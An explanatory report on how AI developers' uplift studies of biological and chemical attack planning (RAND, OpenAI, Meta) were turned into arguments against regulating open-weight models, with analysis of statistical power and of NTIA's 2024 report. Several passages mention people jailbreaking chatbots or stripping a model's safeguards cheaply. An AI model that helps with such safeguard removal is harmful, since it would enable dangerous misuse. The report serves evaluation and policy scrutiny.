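# Developers' "no meaningful uplift" findings as arguments against AI regulation

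## What is a no-uplift finding, and how does it become a case against regulation?

A no-uplift finding is a published result that an AI model gives people little or no extra help with a dangerous task. Uplift is how much better people do the task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually an internet search. The tasks are mostly steps toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for uplift and publish the results.

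In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, cited no-uplift findings as a reason to reject it. People who wanted the US government not to restrict open weights also cited them. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. If a developer releases them openly, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

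### Measuring uplift

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) shows how uplift can be measured. The researchers recruited 90 people online and asked them to pick, from pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space for its length. They randomly assigned each person either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot-like search tool running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The search engine was the baseline, the alternative against which they measured uplift. On four routine comparisons, people using the search engine chose correctly 92.3% of the time, and people using the GPT-3.5 tool did so 95.3% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), so a short write-up could fairly report "no significant uplift".

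In the same experiment, people with the model needed about 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 with search. On a fifth pair, which the researchers picked because the model tended to get it wrong, accuracy with the model fell to 47%, while the search group stayed at 93%. Depending on the task and the measure, then, the model made no detectable difference, roughly halved the time needed, or made people much less accurate. On the routine pairs, people with a search engine already got 92% right, so even a perfect tool could have added only eight points.

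Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and the ratio for the routine SUV choices is about 1.03. If nobody in the baseline group can do the task, the ratio becomes infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning sign because the model has enabled someone to do something they could not do before.

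Vaccaro and colleagues also object to using "no significant difference" as a safety claim. The phrase means only that the data could not distinguish the effect from chance, which often happens in small studies even when the true effect is large. Every study has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of its size would reliably find, and a null result does not rule out anything smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to name in advance the uplift that would worry them, recruit enough people to detect it 95% of the time, and then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect that large. In their view, the published studies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

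A null result can still be sound, because a model that performs well on its own may not help the people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. This gap is the best reason to test people as well as the model. It also means that a null result depends partly on the users' skill, which may improve while the model stays the same.

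Organisations use "uplift" differently, so two companies can both report no uplift and be talking about different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks by bad actors. Anthropic uses it for CBRN risks without defining a method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change between versions of a model.

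### Four kinds of assurance

Developers make these claims mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, and describes those safeguards. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and protections. Both contain developer assurances, which are public statements that a model poses limited risk or that the developer's own precautions are enough. These assurances come in four kinds, which rest on quite different evidence.

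*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of human studies since 2023, in which the entry for a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts reads "No significant uplift". Strictly, that finding applies only to one model, those 30 people and the tasks they attempted.

A developer classifies a model as below a threshold by comparing a measurement, or at least a judgement, with a line that the developer drew. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its CBRN threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The paper criticizes the framework for not specifying how much uplift counts as material. Two honest people could therefore read the same trial and classify the model differently.

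Without running a trial with people, a developer can compare a model with a chosen baseline and claim that it offers nothing beyond what is already available. The result depends on that choice of baseline. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of Apertus, a medium-sized open-weight model, used the web as the baseline. They examined the model's answers about weapons, found no information "beyond what is available on the web", and judged their release candidates safe to release.

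In practice, developers often combine these kinds of finding. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses three of them within a few lines on biological weapons. It reports that an uplift trial showed no gain over a comparable open model (a measurement), calls Beam's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" (a comparison), and rates biological weapons as "Limited" under the developers' framework (a classification). Because the baseline is another open model, the passage does not claim that Beam is no more useful than a search engine, though a hurried reader could conclude that.

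The remaining kind is a promise to test models and hold back if the results are bad. Vaccaro and colleagues collect several. OpenAI undertook to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy CBRN weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, goes further and recommends suspending the release of any open-weight model that crosses a "red line". Only a developer's later conduct, not a test result, can confirm such a promise.

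### From assurance to forbearance

The argument that turns these statements into a case against regulation has three steps:

1. The model adds little risk beyond what people can already do without it.
2. Binding rules have costs, such as compliance work, lost research and harm to small or open developers.
3. So a binding rule is not yet justified.

Scholars as well as companies made this argument. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote that evidence of added risk from open models "remains quite limited". They added that licensing and liability proposals would probably hurt open developers disproportionately, and that policymakers should weigh the unintended consequences of regulation. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, received blunter versions in its 2024 consultation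 on open weights. GitHub, which hosts software projects, told it that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". The software trade group BSA wanted policymakers to consider specific policy options only as the added risk became better understood.

Measurements and comparisons support step 1, the claim that the model adds little risk. A comparison also supports the claim that a rule aimed at the model would achieve little for the burden it imposes, if a search would turn up the same information. A classification supports step 1 using a threshold the developer chose, and it gives step 3 some support by implying that a warning system exists and has not been triggered. A promise has no bearing on present risk, but it supports step 3 by making waiting look safe, since a law can come later or never if the developer will notice trouble and stop.

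No kind of assurance supports step 2, so the evidence on costs has to come from elsewhere, including from how open release works. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that open developers have little ability to monitor or forbid what others do with their models, so they may be unable to meet a duty to answer for downstream use. That would be true even if the models were dangerous.

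Because step 3 says "yet", a person can accept all three steps and still expect to favour regulation in two years' time, and many who made the argument put it that way. Whether the steps follow from one another is a separate question from whether developers' findings were accurate.

The argument is for regulatory forbearance, a decision by lawmakers or officials not to impose a binding rule, or to delay or narrow it. The least visible form is never introducing a bill, since no one has to record a reason. A governor can veto a bill that has passed, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047 in September 2024. Legislators can also pass a law but delay when its duties begin, or write narrower duties for some developers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. A government can also accept voluntary commitments, including developers' own safety frameworks, in place of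 a statute.

Some arguments against regulation don't rely on a no-uplift finding. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued mainly that open weights have benefits, such as giving defenders against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers'.

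### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Uplift is one part of it. A model could double a forger's speed and still add little risk if banks catch the forgeries anyway. A model that provides modest uplift could also add a good deal of risk if many more people start to try forgery.

The version of the idea that later debates borrow comes from Kapoor and colleagues, 25 people from universities, non-profits and companies, including staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. (They wrote in a personal capacity.) They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps:

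1. Identify the threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state have different means.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Phishing emails, for instance, long predate them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: given those risks and defences, does the open model add something or duplicate what is there? One can ask this relative to web search or to a closed model behind a company's interface, whose safeguards also fail at times.
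5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases and reached different conclusions. For the automated discovery of software flaws, attackers already had good tools, defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and nobody had shown criminals succeeding with open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let unskilled people produce them of specific individuals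 on a phone, and there were already victims.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, usually because a baseline was missing. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, repeated the result in a comment to the NTIA, saying that for six of seven areas the studies did not offer "persuasive evidence" of marginal risk. In a plainer account of the framework, Stanford HAI used an MIT study as an example of what to avoid because it lacked a comparison with web search or closed models. The criticism is fair, because a chatbot's ability to provide alarming information is little evidence of added risk if the same information is available in a library.

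But an incomplete study leaves the size of the risk unknown. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that current research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, and that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed. People can easily repeat "nobody has shown that the risk is large" as "the risk is small". A footnote in the same paper offers evidence for the second claim, citing two studies from early 2024, one from RAND and one from OpenAI, as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

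They listed three limits of the framework. It cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk. It covers only known risks. And it can show where developers and, for example, social media platforms should act together, but it cannot make them do so.

They advised governments to fund independent research, to consider further intervention once the uncertainty has shrunk and "if the marginal risks are shown to be significant enough", and to impose heavy compliance burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. This advice puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule, which the six steps of their framework don't require. One could run the same analysis with the opposite default and ask developers to show that the marginal risk is low before they release anything, which is closer to what Tse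 and colleagues recommend.

The idea spread quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts for governments, recorded a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), presented this as "one approach" and cautioned that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over time.

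How much weight the argument deserved in a given policy fight depends on facts that people can check. What did the 2024 studies measure, and how large an effect could they have missed? Who cited the results in the federal decision on open weights and in the debate over SB 1047, and did they claim more than the developers had? Did the tests of 2025 and 2026 support the assurances, and why does each new open release seem to pass the comparison with the last? What happened to the argument once developers began to report higher risk themselves? When is waiting the right response to a null result? Did the assurances reduce external scrutiny, meaning examination by people the developer does not control, such as regulators, government testers, auditors and independent researchers?

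## What did the 2024 studies behind the assurances measure?

In the three best-known studies, experts scored plans or answers that participants wrote about a biological attack. Some participants had a chatbot as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. None of them did any laboratory work. RAND and OpenAI published their studies in January 2024. Meta reported its own, which also covered chemical attacks, that July in the paper on its Llama 3 models.

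Including an internet-only group improved on earlier work. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan an attack, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Nobody in that exercise worked from the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and AI company staff, calls this a missing "critical baseline".

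### RAND's fifteen teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 45 researchers play attackers. Of these, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that also helped design the study. They worked in teams of three, each with a scenario to plan for, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company with a given aim and budget. Each team had seven weeks to write its plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

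The main comparison used 12 of the 15 teams. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Both models date from the summer of 2023. RAND withheld their names so that nobody would draw conclusions about a particular product.

Eight graders, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans. Two worked for RAND and two for Gryphon, and the rest included a retired senior officer and two people from biotechnology investment. They gave each plan a mark from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological or operational feasibility, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then marked again. RAND combined the two marks by taking the square root of their product, so a plan with a 5 for one and a 1 for the other gets 2.2 instead of the 3 an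 ordinary average would give. That seems right because the task fails if either part fails. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own operating income, and the AI laboratories provided access to the models.

The combined scores for the 12 teams were:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
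| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Taking both models together, teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all three were well above that.

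The finding therefore rests on four plans in the baseline group and eight in the other. The published scores imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points on a baseline of 3.5 would be hard to dismiss. For LLM A alone, the interval extends nearly two points in both directions.

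Mouton and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have needed a sample ten times larger. Both figures look optimistic. An observed gap of about one point would just have reached statistical significance, but a true effect of that size would have done so only about half the time. A true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points to be detected four times in five. By the same arithmetic, a gap of 0.22 would need a sample more than 16 times larger to become significant.

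Individual teams also affected the averages considerably. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and got the lowest score in the baseline group, which made the chatbots look better by comparison. Without that scenario, the teams with models would have trailed the baseline group by about 0.6 points.

Three other teams, all with a chatbot, were outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. These results can't show whether the chatbot helped novices, because RAND had no novice team without one to compare them with. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. RAND added it after seeing other teams struggle, and it got the highest score, 5.24. But only four graders marked its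 plan, and the plan skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's chat logs also showed that its score came from careful reading of published research, with little help from the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

RAND tested the models only with their safeguards in place, so its results partly reflect those safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. RAND also did not test models altered by further training. These gaps seriously limit how well the result applies to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards or train it further.

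RAND's strongest evidence is that no plan got a satisfactory score, with or without a model. That is decent evidence that chatbots of mid-2023 did not turn these people into competent attackers within 80 hours. Mouton and colleagues went further, writing that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" the models' capability frontier. But they also say the study might have found no uplift even if the models were dangerous, because the researchers may not have known enough to imitate real attackers and the design may have kept them from developing realistic plans. They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

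Matthew Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND concluded in January that chatbots do not increase the danger of biological attacks by non-state actors. He thought this might overstate the results because the study looked only at planning.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with a shorter task. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone.

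Each participant worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours and completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, trained the participants and supplied the first grader. A second outside expert and then an automated grader checked the first grader's marks. The human graders did not know who had used the model. OpenAI ran the study on its own product and, according to Walsh, paid the experts $100 an hour.

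The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions without refusing. For security reasons, OpenAI gave the students the ordinary version, and some of them spent a fair amount of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Because the two groups differed in both training and model, the benefit to experts cannot be compared with the benefit to students. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

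Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it on a 10-point accuracy scale, which measured whether an answer included all the key steps. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, meaning the detail needed to carry out those steps, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. OpenAI found no improvement in how novel the answers were, how long the tasks took or how difficult people found them. In its analysis, none of the differences was statistically significant. On two of the five tasks, though, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

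Some features of the study could have lowered the measured uplift. Participants in the GPT-4 arms didn't have to use the model, and a few never did. Anyone who missed an early step in a category got no credit for later ones. OpenAI's reason was that an early failure would prevent later success, which is true of a real attempt. But as Walsh points out, someone who got everything except an early step right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right, so the scores wouldn't reflect any help the model gave that person with later steps.

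OpenAI suggests that some of the gain in completeness may come from how participants wrote up their answers. People who paste in a chatbot's answer tend to submit a lot of text, while people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. Accuracy is therefore the better measure, and it is the one people argued about.

### How small an effect could the studies have found?

Whether a null result is evidence that the effect is small depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. For two groups of *n* people each, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

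$$d = (z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{2/n}$$

Here *d* is in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary among people in the same group. $z_{\alpha}$ reflects how strict the test is, and is 1.64 for a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for improvement and gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the study would detect a true effect of size *d* four times in five.

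With 25 people per arm, as in OpenAI's study, *d* comes to 2.49 × 0.283, or about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average person using the model above roughly three-quarters of the people without it. Most readers would call that big, yet a study of this size would fail to detect it one time in five.

OpenAI's actual test was much stricter. It compared the groups on every measure, for each task and for experts and students separately, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state that number, but five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise would make 50 tests and a threshold of 0.1%. That would raise $z_{\alpha}$ from 1.64 to 3.09 and the minimum detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations, meaning the average person with the model would have to outscore about 87% of those without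 it.

The table shows how this changes with the size of the study:

| People per arm | Smallest effect reliably found, one test | Smallest effect reliably found, corrected for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If scores on OpenAI's scale had a standard deviation of two points within each group, the experts' gain of 0.88 points would be 0.44 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, a single uncorrected test would detect it a little less than half the time, and a test corrected for 50 comparisons would detect it about 6% of the time.

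Counting successes has the same problem. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, the level it treated as concerning. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. If one of 25 experts reached it unaided and four of 25 reached it with a model, a standard exact test would give p = 0.17, even though a real fourfold increase would be alarming.

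OpenAI acknowledges that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It explains that everyone who takes part learns something about creating biological threats, and that it wanted to be able to repeat the study with later models, so it kept the number of people exposed as low as it could. Supervised sessions and background checks also cost money. Anyone running such a trial faces these constraints, which make small samples, and so null results, likely whether or not the model is dangerous.

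### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction at all. The correction guards against false positives when a researcher tries dozens of comparisons without a prior hypothesis and reports whichever one looks interesting. With 50 tests at the 5% level and no real effects, one expects two or three false positives. But Marcus said OpenAI's study had an obvious question from the start, whether using a language model makes people more accurate. He concluded that OpenAI's analysis underreported the potential risk, and guessed that this was not deliberate.

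OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure, and so had not needed to adjust for multiple comparisons. The finding of "no significant uplift" therefore depended on how many comparisons the study made.

A total can be significant when none of its parts is, because averaging each person's results over five tasks evens out some of the luck in any one task. With five tasks and two groups, there were also ten comparisons of accuracy, and almost all of them favoured the people with GPT-4. Testing each comparison separately against a 0.1% threshold does not take this pattern into account.

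OpenAI had some reason for caution, however. It measured five outcomes, and three showed no effect. Singling out total accuracy after seeing the results would be a mild form of fishing for significance, even if accuracy was the most natural choice. OpenAI also totaled the tasks each person had completed at its threshold for concern, and the increase for experts was still not significant, though OpenAI describes the effect as moderately large. The footnote gives no p-value and does not make clear whether it refers to the experts, the students or both, so readers cannot tell whether the result it reports would survive a lighter correction, such as one for two groups and five outcomes.

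Marcus still has the stronger argument on the main point. The study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 gives people better access to dangerous information than the internet does, and accuracy measures that most directly. A sensible design would have named average accuracy in advance as the main outcome and treated the other measures as secondary. The data suggest that the version without refusals helped experts somewhat, though how much is very uncertain, and this is a weaker claim than "GPT-4 is dangerous". OpenAI came to nearly the same conclusion, writing that access to that version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

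Its overview instead states that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" claims an upper limit, which a study that can detect only very large effects is poorly suited to set. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points only just reached significance on a single one-sided test, the corresponding confidence interval would run from about zero to about 1.8 points. The study could not settle whether 1.8 points out of 10 counts as mild, and OpenAI says it doesn't know what size of increase would be meaningful.

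The correction is also poorly suited to the study's purpose. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would give warning when a model began to increase access to dangerous information. It notes that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, whereas false negatives may do much more harm in testing for dangerous capabilities. The Bonferroni correction reduces false positives but makes false negatives more likely. With 25 people per arm, a single test would miss a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations about 20% of the time, and a test corrected for 50 comparisons would miss it about 73% of the time.

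### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta's study mattered in a different way, because Meta was about to release the weights of the model it tested. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour exercises in which teams of two planned a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had the internet. The others also had Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, code execution, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This set-up was more generous than OpenAI's and closer to how a determined person would use a model.

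Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on four stages of an attack, for qualities such as scientific accuracy and probability of success. They used a structured process similar to RAND's to settle disagreements, and Meta combined their scores into one. Meta found "no significant uplift", either overall or in separate analyses by model size (70 billion and 405 billion parameters) and by chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with experts, Meta judged the risk that releasing Llama 3 would increase the danger of such attacks to be low.

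Meta's account of the trial does not give the number of teams, the average scores, the size of any difference or a confidence interval. It also does not name the graders or their employers. The 62 volunteers mentioned in the paper belonged to a separate study of hacking. Meta does say that a preliminary study included "a robust power analysis" to ensure the sample was large enough. But even a small sample can detect a large enough effect, so without knowing what effect size Meta had in mind, a reader can't tell what the null result rules out.

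The formula gives some idea of how large a convincing trial would have been. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power requires about 50 teams per arm, or 200 people in all. Comparing chemical and biological scenarios separately, as Meta did, would require that many for each. Meta may have had that many, which would make its evidence better than RAND's, but it did not say so.

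In its hacking study, Meta asked 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half not, to complete one challenge with the internet and then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. It reported "insignificant uplift" for both groups. Because everyone worked without the model first, its effect is mixed up with the effects of practice, fatigue and any difference between the two challenges. Practice would tend to make the model look more useful than it was, which helps Meta's case, but fatigue or a harder second challenge would make it look less useful. Randomizing the order would have dealt with most of this.

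*Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that, as far as the group could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the version it had trained to behave safely. Researchers had already stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, for about $200. The group's claim is partly an inference, because Meta's description of the biological and chemical trial mentions only "Llama 3 models". But if the inference is right, the trial measured the uplift from a model that would refuse some requests, while Meta released a model whose refusals anyone could remove. Testing an altered copy would have been more informative about the release, and OpenAI had shown six months earlier, with its research version of GPT-4, that a developer could run such a test.

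### From three null results to a general conclusion

By the end of 2024, reviewers were treating these results as a consistent body of evidence. Peppin and colleagues reported that the studies comparing models with the internet had all found a "non-significant increase in risk". This is slightly inaccurate, since RAND's pooled result was a decrease, and they list a fourth study, Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model, as finding minor uplift of unclear significance. They concluded that current public models do not "meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. That is a claim about the size of the effect, whereas the studies had used "significantly" to describe whether a difference could be due to chance.

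Several null results do not together show that there is no effect. If three studies each had a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect, all three would miss it about 30% of the time, and a reader who simply counted results would think the studies agreed that there was none. The way to combine small studies is to pool their estimates, but Meta published none. RAND's estimates leaned slightly against the models, and OpenAI's leaned in their favour.

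The studies were also less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte bought in April 2024, took part in most of the work they reviewed, including RAND's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Gryphon may have been the best firm for the job, but if its idea of a realistic task or a good answer was mistaken, several studies would share the mistake. Walsh raises the question of who should fund such tests. Developers have an apparent conflict of interest when they fund tests of their own models, but independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models, like the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts.

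Peppin and colleagues have a stronger argument for low risk that does not depend on these trials. Information is an early step in a long chain that also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent, and by some estimates only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access. RAND makes a related point: of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, 36 used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. If laboratory work is the main obstacle, even a real gain in planning might add little danger. But the argument doesn't support the claim that models don't help with planning, and none of the three studies tested whether a model could help someone with the laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues say that no empirical study had linked better access to information with success at the later steps.

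These studies tested models that have long since been surpassed. RAND tested chatbots from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI's standard model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far attack planning lay beyond the models' abilities, so it might be just out of reach for the next generation or permanently out of reach. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published soon afterward by other RAND researchers, reached a different conclusion. It listed Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models whose release Meta had judged to be low risk, among those that gave accurate instructions.

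## How did a null result enter the 2024 federal decision on open weights?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Commerce Department to consider what the government should do about open weights. The department assigned the question to NTIA, which requested comments in February 2024, held two public events and received 332 written comments. In July it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which recommended against restricting open weights for the time being.

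In the report's chapter on public safety, NTIA went further than either RAND or OpenAI had, writing, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". The tasks concern CBRN weapons, and NTIA was comparing the models with open sources of information on the internet.

The executive order covered dual-use foundation models, which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example it gave was making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. NTIA therefore had to consider what people could do with an altered model.

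NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risks and benefits, an approach that it said commenters generally supported. A risk counted if open-weight models posed more of it than closed models, and more than search engines, other existing technology or smaller AI models. To justify restricting weights, the risk also had to exceed what already-released weights made possible, since nobody can withdraw those. NTIA acknowledged that assessing risks against all three conditions was difficult, because most research examines released models and cannot measure in advance what a future release would add. It also warned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise merely because equally unsafe systems exist.

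### What the developers told NTIA

NTIA's endnotes quote Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on assessing risk, the benefits of openness and controlling misuse, but none of the quotations include results from an uplift trial.

Meta asked for what it called a "marginal risk analysis", comparing open models with earlier technologies and with closed models. Microsoft wanted risk assessments to focus on the features of open weights that create risk and how much risk they add to existing systems. Both companies were asking NTIA to adopt a standard of proof that put the burden on anyone who favoured restrictions, but neither request claimed that the risk was low.

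Google objected to treating models as simply open or closed, and preferred to describe access as a gradient. It also pointed out that open models help safety research, citing researchers who had reduced gender bias in BERT, one of Google's older language models.

OpenAI argued that releasing model weights would add a risk. It described working with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, OpenAI wrote, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and the companies could not have cut them off. NTIA replied that the same episode suggests adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. That is true, but it doesn't address OpenAI's point about what a developer can do after it discovers misuse. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the argument because it keeps its best models closed and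 sells access to them.

The chapter on public safety quotes no comment from Anthropic. Its test of Claude 3 does not appear there either.

Some other companies went further than the large developers. Databricks, a data company that had released its own open model, told NTIA that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", even for the most capable models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, asked NTIA to include dangerous information in books and search results in the baseline, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions.

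RAND also sent a comment but did not treat its own null result as settling the matter. It wrote that open weights help people find flaws and biases in models, but it recommended considering structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface without releasing the weights. RAND thought this could provide many of the benefits of openness with less of the risk.

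The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also accepted the marginal-risk approach and used it to warn that a developer's decision to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model is "far from final". It noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, someone had retrained it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans but are not known to cause disease.

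### A sentence without a source

In the passage on CBRN weapons, NTIA first reports some experts' view that open weights could help bad actors because nobody can trace the weights' distribution, especially as models become better laboratory assistants. After the sentence about "no current models," NTIA warns that future models may pose risks, particularly if developers train them on confidential or specially selected data or if the models become much better at multi-step reasoning.

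The only source given for the claim is an endnote describing a possible exception to it. The endnote offers "one counterpoint", AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts protein shapes, and cites a Google DeepMind blog post. AlphaFold is a specialised scientific tool, which suggests that NTIA had chatbots in mind when it wrote "no current models". But the phrase covers every kind of model, and a few paragraphs earlier NTIA had worried that biological design tools might create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what is already available.

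The nearby notes do cite the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, but for other claims. One note differs between the report's PDF and its web version. In the PDF, it cites a 2023 paper by Terwilliger and colleagues on the limits of AlphaFold's predictions, while on NTIA's *Public Safety* web page it cites RAND.

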